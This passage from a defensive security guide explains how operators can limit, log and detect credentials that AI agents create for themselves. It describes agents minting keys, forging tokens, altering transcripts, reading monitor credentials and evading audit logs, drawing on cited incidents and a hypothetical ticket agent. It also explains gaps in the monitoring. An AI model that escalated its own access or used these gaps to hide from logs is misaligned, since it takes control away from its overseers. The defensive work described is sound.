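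Even then, an agent with shell access could create a key by running a script, and SEAgent would detect only the shell call. AWS or Entra can reject the request to create the key, whichever tool sent it and whatever the agent's reason, so the operator should set the block there first.

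## Making credentials expire

Organisation-wide blocks on new keys have exceptions, and some services offer no such block. If the ticket agent gets a key through one of these gaps and nobody notices, only an expiry date will end its access. If the orders database had limited every new key to 24 hours, the seven-week-old key would have stopped working after a day, whether or not the administrator knew it existed.

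Expiry only works if the system that accepts the credentials enforces a time limit on all of them. If a company sets expiry dates only for the credentials on its access list, an agent's unauthorised credential can still last forever.

### How many credentials are live at once

If a company creates credentials at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the number that work at any moment:

live credentials = credentials created per day × lifetime in days

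A company that creates 50 credentials a day, each lasting 90 days, has 4,500 live at a time. If each lasts an hour, the company has about two live at a time (50 ÷ 24), or about six if it creates them all during an eight-hour working day. If they never expire, the number keeps growing and reaches 18,250 after a year.

The same formula applies to unauthorised keys. If the ticket agent made one every 20 days, as in the earlier example, and each key expired after 24 hours, the company would have a working unauthorised key about 5% of the time.

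A short lifetime doesn't limit what an agent does before the credential expires. In June, agents at OpenAI created their first administrator account 13 minutes after obtaining an administrator token, so a one-hour limit on tokens would not have stopped them. A rule that disabled new administrator accounts after a day unless a person confirmed them could have cut the accounts' lifetime from nine days to one. But the agents might have been able to turn that rule off, since they were administrators.

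### How long secrets last without an expiry date

People often fail to revoke keys, passwords and certificates after they leak. GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub for these secrets and has repeatedly retested the ones it confirmed as working in 2022. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* says that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. If owners kept revoking them at that year's pace, half of the secrets still working in January 2026 would still work in 2033.

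GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from alarming figures. It doesn't say how many secrets it retested, and it can test only secrets for services it has built a checker for. It also estimates that about 10% of valid secrets could do little harm, for example because they give access only to a test system.

The report's other widely quoted figure is that long-lived secrets made up 60.4% of the problems the company flagged among customers of one of its products. A later GitGuardian blog post presents this as the share of identities that held long-lived secrets, which is a much stronger claim.

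A second vendor study supports the same conclusion. Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* followed 10,000 working secrets that appeared on GitHub in autumn 2023 and tested them daily. After 31 days, 74% still worked, so the "never" in the title overstates the result. Most owners who revoked a key did so within three days. Truffle Security, which published the study, makes tools for finding secrets.

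The best independent evidence comes from *Keys on Doormats* (2026), in which university researchers searched the public code of websites for working keys. They found that keys stayed visible for 12 months on average. Within two weeks of the researchers emailing the owners, the number of keys on display fell by half, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked. Some owners may have thought that removing a key from the page was enough.

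Certificates make a useful comparison because they expire. *Private Key Leaks* (Ferry and Valadon, 2026) used GitGuardian's data to match leaked private keys to 139,767 certificates. About 2% of these (2,622) were still valid, although the study found only 80 that had been revoked. Some had no doubt expired before their keys leaked, but GitGuardian reports that half of the keys belonged to a valid certificate at the time of the leak. Expiry therefore probably ended far more of the exposure than revocation did.

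A key an agent makes for itself could well outlast a leaked key, because it has no owner to warn. Expiry would have been especially useful for Klue's old testing credential and would have cost the company almost nothing.

### Issuing tokens without a stored key

The operator first decides how long a credential should last. The authorization server should set that limit and refuse any request for a longer lifetime, because an agent that can choose the lifetime could give itself a credential that lasts a year.

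Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens expire within an hour, sooner for riskier systems, and possibly after a single use for the riskiest. Their draft is written for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, but an hour is a sensible starting point for a company too.

To get a token, the agent has to prove which program it is. If it uses a stored key to do this, the token's short lifetime offers little protection, because anyone who copies the key can keep requesting tokens. Workload identity federation removes the need for that key. It lets one system accept the identity of a workload (a running program) once another system has checked it.

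Suppose the ticket agent runs on AWS and the company moves its orders data to Google Cloud. Under the method in Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation*, the agent gets access as follows:

1. AWS gives the running agent a temporary credential that identifies its role.
2. The agent presents proof of that identity to Google's token service.
3. The token service verifies the proof and checks the operator's conditions, such as a requirement for one particular AWS role.
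4. If everything matches, the service returns a short-lived token that the agent can use to read the orders.

The operator must decide which outside identities may make this exchange. Strict limits matter most when anyone can use the outside system, as with GitHub, because a stranger's program could otherwise pass the same check. The operator also chooses whether the token gives direct access to the data or lets the agent act as a service account. Google Cloud recommends direct access, although some of its APIs don't fully support it.

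Agent platforms have begun to use federation. CrewAI, which runs agents for other companies, can fetch a short-lived token at the start of each run instead of using a long-lived Google key.

With federation, the agent has no permanent key to copy, but it can repeat the exchange for as long as it keeps running on AWS. Anyone who can edit the conditions can let in another outside program without creating a key. Operators should treat permission to edit them as the power to issue credentials, and withhold it from agents.

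### Binding a token to one machine

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the ticket agent posted its token on a message board, any other agent could use it until it expired.

A bound token works only with a private key on the agent's machine. When the authorization server issues the token, it ties the token to the matching public key. The agent's machine must prove with each request that it holds the private key, or the ticket system refuses the token. Microsoft compares this to printing the buyer's name and photo on a park pass.

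Binding a token to a private key is strongest when a security chip stores the key and prevents it from being copied. If the key is in an ordinary file beside the token, a thief can copy both. Bound tokens could have stopped the Drift theft only if the intruder couldn't also take the private keys from the same cloud environment.

Both the program and the service have to support binding, and many don't. The security company ERNW (2026) partly bypassed Microsoft's version in its default configuration. Even perfect binding wouldn't stop the ticket agent from misusing its own token on its own machine.

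### Stopping an agent from extending its own access

Expiry does not end an agent's access if the agent can keep renewing it by repeating an exchange or using a refresh token. It also fails if the agent can choose a credential's lifetime or holds the signing key. The operator should therefore stop all renewal at the task's end date and keep signing keys where no workload can read them.

The end date in the ticket agent's entry on the access list matters because the agent can keep renewing its access until then. Its access token for the ticket system lasts an hour, but its refresh token lasts from 7 December 2026 to 31 March 2027. That is 114 days, or 2,736 one-hour tokens in a row. The formula for live credentials should also use the renewal period instead of the token's lifetime. If a company issues 50 one-hour tokens a day, about two are live at any time, but if programs can renew each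 for 90 days, the company has 4,500 live grants of access.

Some servers extend a refresh token each time a program uses it. If each use adds 30 days, an agent that renews daily never loses access. The operator needs a final date that renewal can't move:

new token's expiry = the earlier of (time of issue + normal lifetime) and (end of task)

For example, if a task has to end at 15:00 and the agent renews its one-hour token at 14:50, the new token should last ten minutes. Without a limit tied to the end of the task, it would last until 15:50.

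A support agent always has another ticket to answer, so the operator should limit how long its access lasts for each ticket as well as overall. The simplest way is to keep the refresh token in the software that starts each run, where the agent can't read it. When a ticket opens, that software gives the agent an access token for the ticket system. Each token lasts at most an hour, and the software renews it until the ticket closes or a fixed limit is reached.

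The server can also replace the refresh token at every renewal and reject the old one. If a thief and the agent both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the theft at the second attempt. According to ERNW, Entra doesn't do this for public clients, which are apps that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a user's laptop. Replacing the token helps defend against theft, but it doesn't stop an agent from renewing its own access.

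Signing keys need stronger protection than any token, because anyone who holds a signing key can create new tokens with any expiry date. The draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid for NIST calls for hardware protection of these keys in all but low-risk federal systems. For high-risk systems it requires a hardware security module, a separate device that stores the key and signs tokens with it. An agent that took over the authorization server might still get the device to sign tokens, but it couldn't copy the key to use later.

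### Replacing keys that last for months

The courier's API key lasts until March, so the company may want to rotate it (replace it with a new one) before then. An administrator normally creates a second key, switches the agent to it, checks that nothing still uses the first, and then deletes the first. If she forgets to delete the first key, both keys will work. The agent shouldn't rotate the key itself, because it would need the power to issue keys.

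Rotation is also no substitute for expiry, because it affects only the keys the operator knows about. If the ticket agent had secretly made a key in the courier's account, the company could replace the official key every month and the agent's key would still work.

NIST's draft recommends using a signing key for at most 30 days when a cloud provider uses one key for many customers, three months when each customer has its own, and a year for an organisation's own system. These periods are too long to be the main protection against an agent. The stolen key at OpenAI was back in use after six days, and if keys had been replaced every 30 days, there would have been only a one-in-five chance that it had been replaced by then.

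Short-lived tokens make signing keys easier to replace. During a routine replacement, services have to keep accepting the old key until the last token it signed expires, or some programs will lose access early. This overlap lasts about an hour with one-hour tokens, but a year with one-year tokens.

### Ending access before the expiry date

An hour is still a long time for a credential to last if the operator discovers the misuse after five minutes. Disabling the agent in the directory doesn't cancel the signed tokens it already holds, which in Entra can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

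Continuous access evaluation closes part of this gap by having Entra notify the services that accept its tokens, which then refuse the affected tokens before they expire. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, this happens when a service principal is disabled, deleted or rated high-risk by Microsoft's detection system. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator who suspects an app can also mark it as compromised, which has the same effect.

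For service principals, however, the feature works only with Microsoft Graph, and the app has to request it. It doesn't cover managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft manages for the customer. If the ticket agent read mail through Graph and orders from a separate database, disabling the agent could quickly end its access to mail but let it keep reading orders until its database token expired.

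Coverage is also thin for employees' tokens, which matters when an agent works under an employee's login. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) checked tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found support in 33 (about 4.5%). Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) likewise calls the picture "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft's version.

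Where the feature worked in ERNW's tests, SharePoint and Teams mostly refused a token within 10 to 40 seconds of an event, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times. Microsoft warned of delays of up to 15 minutes when it introduced the feature.

However, Microsoft lets some of these tokens last up to 28 hours because it can cancel them if something happens. This tradeoff works poorly against self-granted access, because cancellation depends on someone or something detecting a problem. ERNW found the longer lifetime at 7 of the 33 services. An operator can return the lifetime to 60–90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency, a Conditional Access rule on how often people must sign in again.

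Microsoft's list of events doesn't include removing a role, and ERNW leaves open whether doing so affects tokens that Entra has already issued. If an agent has given itself a role, an administrator should therefore remove the role and also disable the agent's identity.

### What short lifetimes cost

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes as a general remedy but dropped the idea after finding that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks" (quoted by ERNW). Each renewal can fail, and if the authorization server goes down, every agent with one-hour tokens will stop within an hour. Renewing after 40 minutes would leave 20 minutes to try again, but a longer outage would still stop the support desk.

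Teams also keep using old secrets because they fear outages. GitGuardian points out that teams copy the same secret into build systems, code repositories and software packages, so replacing it can break systems they have forgotten use it. The company doesn't count these outages, so its report can't show whether the fear is justified. Very short lifetimes may reduce this risk, because nobody can renew a token by hand every hour and the team has to automate renewal from the start. With a yearly key, the person who knew how to replace it may have left by the time it expires.

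The identity software company SailPoint warns in *Continuous Access Evaluation* that long operations fail if access is revoked partway through. A task can also be blocked if its token expires before the agent finishes, and the agent may respond by looking for another credential, as in the earlier cases.

The operator should therefore give the agent a permitted way to continue, such as asking for more time or passing the ticket to a person. Suppose 2% of the support desk's 500 daily tickets took longer than the limit. Someone would have to handle ten requests a day, which is manageable. At 20%, there would be 100 requests a day, and the limit would be too short.

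The hardest cases are services that offer only permanent keys. If the courier were one of them, the company could keep the key in a gateway, a small program that adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them. The agent would never see the key, and the company could close the gateway when the task ended. But if the agent could sign in to the courier's website and make another permanent key there, the company couldn't set that key to expire, so someone would have to find it.

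## Finding new credentials in audit logs

Most large services write an audit log entry when somebody creates a key or an account, or grants access. The entry usually arrives within minutes, even if nobody uses the new credential. But it only helps if logging was on at the time, the operator still has the entry, and someone can tell an unauthorised credential from the many legitimate ones.

### What an entry records

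Suppose the ticket agent runs under a Google Cloud service account that still has permission to create keys. At 11:40 it makes a key for another account, one that can read orders. In the format of Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts*, shortened and with invented names, the entry would look like this:

```
{
  "timestamp": "2026-12-14T11:40:07Z",
  "protoPayload": {
    "authenticationInfo": {
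      "principalEmail": "agent-tickets-01@shop.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
    },
    "methodName": "google.iam.admin.v1.CreateServiceAccountKey",
    "request": {
      "name": "projects/-/serviceAccounts/orders-reader@shop.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
    }
  }
}
```

The log entry records who acted, what they did, which account the key belongs to, and when. It doesn't record why the key was created or whether anyone approved it, so the operator has to find that information elsewhere.

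The table lists the most useful events in five common systems. CloudTrail is AWS's audit log, and its events are named after the API calls they record.

| System | New access | Event name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Entra | Secret or certificate | `Update application - Certificates and secrets management`; `Add service principal credentials` |
| Microsoft Entra | User | `Add user` |
| Microsoft Entra | App and its identity | `Add application`; `Add service principal` |
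| Microsoft Entra | Role or permission | `Add member to role`; `Add app role assignment to service principal` |
| Microsoft Entra | Consent | `Consent to application`; `Add delegated permission grant` |
| AWS CloudTrail | Access key | `CreateAccessKey` |
| AWS CloudTrail | User or password | `CreateUser`; `CreateLoginProfile` |
| AWS CloudTrail | Role or permission | `CreateRole`; `AttachUserPolicy`; `PutUserPolicy`; `UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` |
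| AWS CloudTrail | Temporary token | `AssumeRole`; `GetSessionToken` |
| Google Cloud | Service account key | `google.iam.admin.v1.CreateServiceAccountKey` |
| Google Cloud | Service account | `google.iam.admin.v1.CreateServiceAccount` |
| Google Cloud | Role | `SetIamPolicy`; `google.iam.admin.v1.SetIAMPolicy` |
| Google Cloud | Temporary token | `GenerateAccessToken` |
| GitHub | SSH key or deploy key | `public_key.create` |
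| GitHub | Access for a personal token | `personal_access_token.access_granted`; `org_credential_authorization.grant` |
| GitHub | Member | `org.add_member` |
| GitHub | Role | `org.update_member` |
| GitHub | Consent | `integration_installation.create`; `oauth_authorization.create` |
| GitHub | OAuth token | `oauth_access.create` |
| Kubernetes | Service account | `create` on `serviceaccounts` |
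| Kubernetes | Role | `create` on `rolebindings` or `clusterrolebindings` |
| Kubernetes | Token | `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` |

Microsoft warns that its event names change periodically and that its published list may lag behind the product. GitHub's event names have also changed between editions of its documentation. An operator should therefore create one of each type of credential in a test environment and check which log entries appear.

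A search can miss an event because its name is slightly different or because it is in another log. Entra's events also go to a broader Microsoft 365 log, where many names end in a full stop, and Microsoft's *Audit log activities* explains that a search command must include it. Google Cloud writes `SetIamPolicy` for a change to a project and `SetIAMPolicy` for a change to a service account. On GitHub, some consents and tokens appear only in an employee's personal security log, which the company may be unable to read.

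A search can also fail when a program skips the usual steps. When an administrator gives an app a new permission through Microsoft's web portal, Entra records `Update application` and then `Consent to application`. In *Hunting M365 Invaders*, a guide from the log analysis company Splunk, Velazco used a script to repeat the step in which Midnight Blizzard gave its apps access to mailboxes. Entra recorded only one event, `Add app role assignment to service principal`. A rule that searched for consent events would have missed the most important grant in that intrusion. It could easily miss an agent's grant too, since agents often work through scripts and programming interfaces.

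### How long entries last and how late they arrive

| Log | On by default? | Default retention | Typical delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Entra audit log | Yes | 7 days on the free plan, 30 days on paid plans | 2 to 5 minutes |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | Yes, for changes to users, roles and keys | 90 days | About 5 minutes |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity log | Yes | 400 days | Varies |
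| Google Cloud Data Access log | No, except for the BigQuery data warehouse | 30 days | Varies |
| GitHub audit log | Yes | 180 days, but 7 days for Git events such as copying code | Varies |
| Kubernetes audit log | No | Operator decides | Depends on setup |

If an administrator finds a seven-week-old key in Entra, the log entry showing who created it will already have expired, even on a paid plan. Microsoft doesn't restore expired entries when a customer upgrades. In AWS, Google Cloud or GitHub, the entry for a key that old would still be available. Operators should export all these logs to their own storage and keep them for at least a year, since several intruders described earlier went unnoticed for months.

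AWS's free history is also awkward to search. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* explains that each search covers one account and one region and can filter on only one attribute besides time. AWS records changes to users and keys under its Northern Virginia region, so an administrator whose servers run elsewhere would find none of these changes if she searched only her servers' region. A company with hundreds of accounts needs a single trail (AWS's term for a continuing export) that covers them all.

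Google Cloud always records new keys, but it records new short-lived tokens only if the operator turns on Data Access logs. According to Google Cloud's *Service Account Credentials audit logging*, the operator can't turn these on for token creation alone, only for the whole IAM service (which manages identities and permissions) or more. The logs can be large, and Google may charge for them, but they are worth having for any project in which an agent works. Without them, an agent that can call `GenerateAccessToken` can take on another account's access without leaving a record of the request. Google Cloud's *API Keys audit logging* also counts reading the text of an existing API key as data access, so an agent could copy a key unrecorded if the logs are off.

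Kubernetes is the weakest of the five by default. Trend Micro notes that it records nothing until the operator supplies an audit policy, a file of rules on what to log. Kubernetes applies the first rule that matches each request, so a broad "don't log" rule near the top can exclude requests that later rules would have recorded. The sample policy in GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* logs new service account tokens at the "metadata" level, which records who asked and when but leaves out the response. That is the right level, because logging the response would expose a usable token to anyone who could read the log. Google's managed version of Kubernetes sends most creation events to the Admin Activity log, according to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*, so its customers have better logging by default.

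Microsoft Entra audit entries appear within two minutes in 95% of cases and within five minutes in 99%, according to Microsoft figures republished by the monitoring company InfraSOS. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Audit and Logging*, a government guide to Microsoft 365, lists a wait of 24 hours for Entra events. The 24-hour figure probably applies to the Microsoft 365 log that combines events from many products, and the shorter figures to Entra's own log. An operator who wants fast alerts should read Entra's own log.

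AWS delivers log entries about five minutes after the event on average but doesn't guarantee that time. Tracebit, a security company, measured the delay and found AWS's figure accurate. For the other systems, an operator can create a test key and time how long its log entry takes to appear. Doing this before an incident is important because Microsoft says a newly connected log system may take a day to receive its first data, and one of Microsoft's analysis tools may take three days.

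### A detection rule in five steps

The alerting rule should flag only credentials that an agent created and nobody approved. Alerting on every new credential would give staff too many alerts about ordinary work.

1. Collect every creation event from the systems the agent can reach, including requests that the system refused.
2. Find the identity that started the action. If an agent borrows a Google service account, for example, the log lists the account first and the agent in a separate field, `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`.
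3. Look up that identity on the access list. If it belongs to an agent, continue. If it doesn't belong to any known agent, employee or program, alert immediately, because an agent may have created it earlier.
4. Look for an approval that names the same agent, the same target and at least as much access as the agent obtained. Someone must have given it before the event, and the agent must not have used it already.
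5. If there is no such approval, alert the agent's owner and the security team.

Step 2 is easier when a service marks agents in its log. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a field called `actor_is_agent` and another that identifies the agent's session. However, GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* doesn't list `actor_is_agent` among the fields for `org_credential_authorization.grant`, the event logged when a member authorises a token for single sign-on. A rule that searches only for marked agents could therefore miss it. GitHub's instructions are also about its Copilot agent, so another company's agent using an employee's token may well look like the employee. Matching identities against the access list is more reliable than searching for marked agents.

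The approval in step 4 has to come from a system that no agent can edit, or an agent could write its own approval. The approval also has to be specific. If the head of IT once wrote that the deployment agent "may create keys", with no target or end date, every key the agent ever makes will match.

### Running the rule on the ticket agent

The log entry for the 11:40 key should reach the operator's log system by about 11:45. The rule finds `agent-tickets-01` in the entry and checks the access list, which forbids that agent from creating credentials in any system. No approval exists, so the rule alerts Whitlock and the security team a few minutes after the agent made the key. They can disable it before lunch, whereas the key in the earlier example lasted seven weeks.

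If the operator had already removed the permission, the agent's request would have failed, but the attempt would still be worth an alert. It would suggest that the agent was stuck on a ticket and looking for another way to finish it. Such an agent may try something else next, but so far there is nothing to clean up.

If the agent were signed in as Whitlock, the rule would miss the key because the key would look like an employee's. The rule would also miss a key that the agent made on the courier's website, unless the courier recorded the event and let the company export it. When an issuing service creates credentials for the deployment agent, the log lists the service as their creator, so the service has to record which agent asked for them and which approval the service relied on.

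The rule could have alerted OpenAI staff to the two new administrator accounts on the evening of 26 June, the night before the port-sweep alert and more than a week before the outage. Some record of the accounts' creation evidently existed, because the company later dated both to the minute. However, the agents already had administrator rights on the server, so the rule would have worked only if the server had immediately sent that record elsewhere.

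If the rule had covered all software identities, it would have caught the old test app granting mailbox access in the Midnight Blizzard attack. It would still have missed the Drift theft, because that intruder created nothing in the customers' systems.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a large company runs 20,000 agent sessions a day and one session in 10,000 creates unauthorised access. That makes two bad sessions a day. A detector that catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest will produce, on average:

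- true alerts: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day
- false alerts: 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 a day

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of sessions that create unauthorised access, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that set it off. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, 202 alerts take about 34 hours, more than a full working day for four people. Staff who find nothing in the first hundred alerts will probably stop looking carefully.

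Cutting the false-alarm rate, f, to 0.01% leaves about four alerts a day, two of them true, and one person can check them all in 40 minutes. Improving the detection rate, d, would help far less, because a detector that caught every bad session but still had a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 200 false alerts a day for two true ones.

Checking new credentials against approval records is a practical way to reduce false alarms. Suppose 1% of sessions create credentials for good reasons, mostly because deployment agents are setting up servers. A rule that alerts on every new credential raises about 200 false alarms a day. Skipping credentials with a matching approval on record reduces that to two if 99% of the approvals are recorded, or 20 if only 90% are. The rule's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how carefully staff record approvals, and a better detector can't make up for missing records.

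Detection is easier for a support desk with 500 sessions a day. At the same rates, it would get one bad session every 20 days, and a 1% false-alarm rate would mean five false alerts a day. But its false-alarm rate should be close to zero, because its agents should never create credentials.

The detector misses 5% of unauthorised credentials. At the large company that is about 36 a year, so the operator also needs expiry dates and access reviews.

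### Ready-made rules

Vendors sell or publish rules that cover parts of this work. Songer's *Entra ID Service Principal Credentials Created by Unusual User* provides a rule that flags new app credentials added by a user who doesn't normally add them. It would suit the ticket agent, whose first key would be unusual, better than the deployment agent, which makes keys every day, so a bad one wouldn't be unusual.

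Some of Velazco's rules detect bursts, such as one user creating more than three service principals in ten minutes. These may catch an intruder setting up several apps but would miss an agent that needs only one key. Another rule is closer to what an operator needs because it alerts whenever one service principal grants permissions to another, even if this happens only once.

Google Cloud's *Discovery* describes an alert specifically for agents. It appears when an agent makes an unauthorised API call to a project other than its own, and it includes the agent's identity. Google rates the alert "low" severity by default, so a team that reads only high-severity alerts would miss it. The alert also wouldn't cover a key that the agent created inside its own project.

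After the Hugging Face attack, the security company Elastic matched its existing detection rules to each stage of it. One rule flags requests to Kubernetes for tokens, which the agents made at Hugging Face to get the identities of storage programs. That rule needs tuning because Kubernetes itself constantly requests tokens for the programs it runs. Elastic also describes signs that an agent is behind an attack, such as repeating a command that has already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed one. It recommends using these signs only as context for other alerts.

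Elastic doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates for its rules, and its demonstration of an AI tool for linking alerts used a replay with mock data. An operator therefore can't tell how many alerts to expect. The best way to find out is to run a rule over last month's logs before turning on its alerts, then count the matches and check a sample by hand.

### Forged tokens leave no creation event

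Rules that look for creation events cannot catch a token forged with a stolen signing key, like the one at OpenAI, because the issuing server has no record of the token.

Microsoft's customers faced the same problem from mid-May 2023, when a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged tokens and read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let the key work for business and government accounts too. The group didn't need to add a user, an app or a key to any victim's directory.

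The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June, when an alert it had written for `MailItemsAccessed` events picked up mail access by an unexpected app. These events record when a person or program opens messages and which app they used. CISA and the FBI said at the time that they knew of no other log event that would have detected the intrusion.

At that time, Microsoft provided `MailItemsAccessed` only with its more expensive licences, one of which the State Department had paid for. A victim on a cheaper licence would have had no such record, so it couldn't have detected the theft or worked out afterwards which messages the intruders had read. Microsoft later extended the event to standard customers, as Velazco notes, and doubled the standard retention of its Microsoft 365 audit log from 90 to 180 days. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on turning on and searching the newly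 available logs. Operators should still check which events their licences cover, because an event that isn't logged can't be distinguished in the log from one that never happened.

### Comparing tokens in use with tokens issued

A forged token does appear in one place, the logs of the service that accepts it. If the authorization server records every token it issues, the operator can look for tokens that a service accepted but the server never issued:

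suspect tokens = tokens used − tokens issued

Suppose the company's authorization server issued 1,200 tokens yesterday, and the company's services recorded 1,150 different tokens in use. Some tokens normally go unused. If 1,149 of the used tokens match the server's records, the remaining one is either forged or missing its record, and somebody should investigate it today.

For this comparison to work, the server has to record an identifier for each token, and every service has to log that identifier with each request. The identifier should be a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the whole token, because a forged token with different contents will have a different hash. A serial number isn't enough, since a forger could copy one from a genuine token. GitHub's audit events can include the token's ID and its hash. The comparison should wait for late log entries, so running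 it once an hour is reasonable.

Large systems avoid checking every token with a central server, for the reasons Galluzzo and Regenscheid gave earlier. Comparing records afterwards doesn't slow down requests, but a forged token will work until the next comparison. At OpenAI, an hourly comparison could have exposed the forged administrator token on 13 July, six days before the company noticed anything, if agents couldn't alter the records.

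The same method works for keys. When a program uses a Google service account key to get a token, later log entries usually identify the key in the `serviceAccountKeyName` field. An operator can compare those keys with the access list and find an unauthorised one the first time an agent uses it, even if nobody noticed its creation. In Entra, the equivalent is the service principal sign-in log, which Microsoft keeps separate from sign-ins by people. Velazco points out that the Microsoft 365 log leaves out service principal sign-ins by default, so a team that reads only that log will miss them.

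This comparison won't catch everything. If an agent copies a genuine token, the copy has the same hash, so the operator has to look for other signs, such as one token in use from two addresses. If an agent tricks the server into issuing a token, as happened at OpenAI in June, the token will be in the records, so the comparison won't flag it. When an outside company issues the tokens, only that company has the full list, so in the Storm-0558 case only Microsoft could have made the comparison for all the victims.

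### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

No agent should have permission to delete or write audit log entries. An agent that can delete entries can remove the evidence of a key, perhaps while clearing disk space to finish a task, and one that can write them can make a false record look genuine.

The main cloud logs are well protected against tampering by default. Microsoft says nobody can change or delete entries in Entra's audit log. Google Cloud doesn't let customers turn off or delete Admin Activity logs. AWS lets an administrator stop or delete a trail, but AWS still collects the 90-day event history.

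The extra logs are less secure. Cado Security's *How to be IR prepared in Google Cloud Platform (GCP)* points out that customers can disable the route that sends Data Access logs to storage. Those logs contain the token events, so an agent with permission to do this could keep the most useful record of its own tokens from being stored. A Kubernetes audit log is often a file on one of the cluster's main machines, where anyone with root access can edit it.

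The operator should send a copy of every log, as soon as the system writes it, to a separate account that no agent can sign in to. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* advises applying the same access rules to the copy as to the original. Google Cloud lets customers keep logs for up to ten years. The operator should also set an immediate alert for any attempt to turn off logging. The events to watch for in AWS are `StopLogging` and `DeleteTrail`. A normally busy log that stops receiving entries should raise an alert too, because a broken export and a deliberate stop look the same from outside.

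Credentials for the monitoring system shouldn't be in a store that any agent can reach. In July, agents at OpenAI read credentials for the tool that was supposed to monitor them.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key or password that has no legitimate use and opens nothing of value. The operator puts it where an agent or intruder might look, such as a configuration file or a store of secrets, and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. Decoys cause very few false alarms because nobody has a good reason to try them, and those few come mostly from security scans and curious employees.

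Decoy credentials are useful for catching agents that search for credentials and try whatever they find, as the agents at OpenAI and Hugging Face did. Suppose five of the 100 credentials in a store are decoys. An agent that tries ten at random has about a 42% chance of using at least one decoy, and the chance rises to 97% if it tries 50. Real agents don't choose at random, so the decoys should have ordinary names and sit beside credentials that look useful for the agent's task.

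A decoy AWS key is easy to set up. The operator creates a user with no permissions, makes a key for it and monitors CloudTrail for any use of that key. An alert should arrive about five minutes after someone tries it. The operator has to keep the list of decoys where agents can't read it, and tell the staff who review access about the decoys, or those staff will delete them as leftovers.

Decoys don't detect an agent that makes a new key with its own permissions, which the ticket agent could do without looking at any other credential. Decoys therefore can't replace the detection rule, but they are a useful addition to it, especially for the stolen and forgotten credentials that creation events don't cover.

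### What transcripts add

An operator can see from the audit log that the ticket agent created a key at 11:40. The transcript may also show that the agent's token had expired halfway through a ticket and that the agent wrote "I'll create a key so I can finish". The operator can then prevent a repeat by giving the agent a way to ask for more time.

Transcripts also cover actions that never reach the company's audit logs, such as opening an account on a public website or editing a file that controls root access. An operator can also compare the transcripts with the logs. If a command that created a key has no matching log entry, the system may not be recording that kind of event. If a log entry has no matching command, the agent may have run a script that created the credential, or someone else may be using the agent's identity.

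Some products now make this comparison easier. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that companies can send agents' prompts, responses and tool calls to their own log systems. GitHub shortens records that would exceed 1 MB, so a very long response may be incomplete. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes how each code change by its cloud-based coding agent links to the session that produced it, so an investigator who finds a suspicious change to a build script can go straight to that session.

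A second model can read transcripts for signs that an agent is looking for credentials, which could give a warning before the agent creates one. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised an alert a day before the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that this can work. The base-rate problem is more severe here, because an agent may mention keys and permissions in many harmless sessions. An agent may also create a key without writing down a reason.

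The software that runs the agent should record the transcript and send it straight to storage that the agent can't change, because METR found that agents at OpenAI had altered some of their transcripts. Access to the stored copies should also be limited, because support transcripts contain whatever customers paste into their tickets, which at Cloudflare included 104 working tokens.

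## Reviewing access that already exists

Audit logs are good for spotting new access but much less useful for finding access that has been in place for years. An access review checks whether each identity still needs the access it has, so it works even if nobody noticed when that access began.

A review can find a key whose log entry expired long ago, or an agent whose owner has left the company. It can also find access that somebody properly approved for a job that has since ended, as with Microsoft's forgotten test app. A daily comparison with the access list would miss that access because it is on the list.

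### How a review works

The operator first decides what access to review and who should review it. For the ticket agent, the obvious reviewer is its owner, Whitlock. Microsoft likewise makes an agent's sponsor responsible for access reviews without giving the sponsor technical administration rights. Whitlock knows which tickets the agent answers but may not know what a particular database permission allows, so the database's owner should review those permissions with her.

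When a review opens in Entra, the system takes a snapshot of current access, so changes made during the review aren't covered until the next one. The reviewer sees who has access, when each last signed in, and a recommendation, such as removing anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days. According to Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks*, Entra can also recommend removal when someone's access differs from that of colleagues in the same reporting line. That comparison is little help with an agent that does a job nobody else does.

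The reviewer approves or denies each item, or selects "Don't know". Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains that "Don't know" leaves the access in place, just as approval does.

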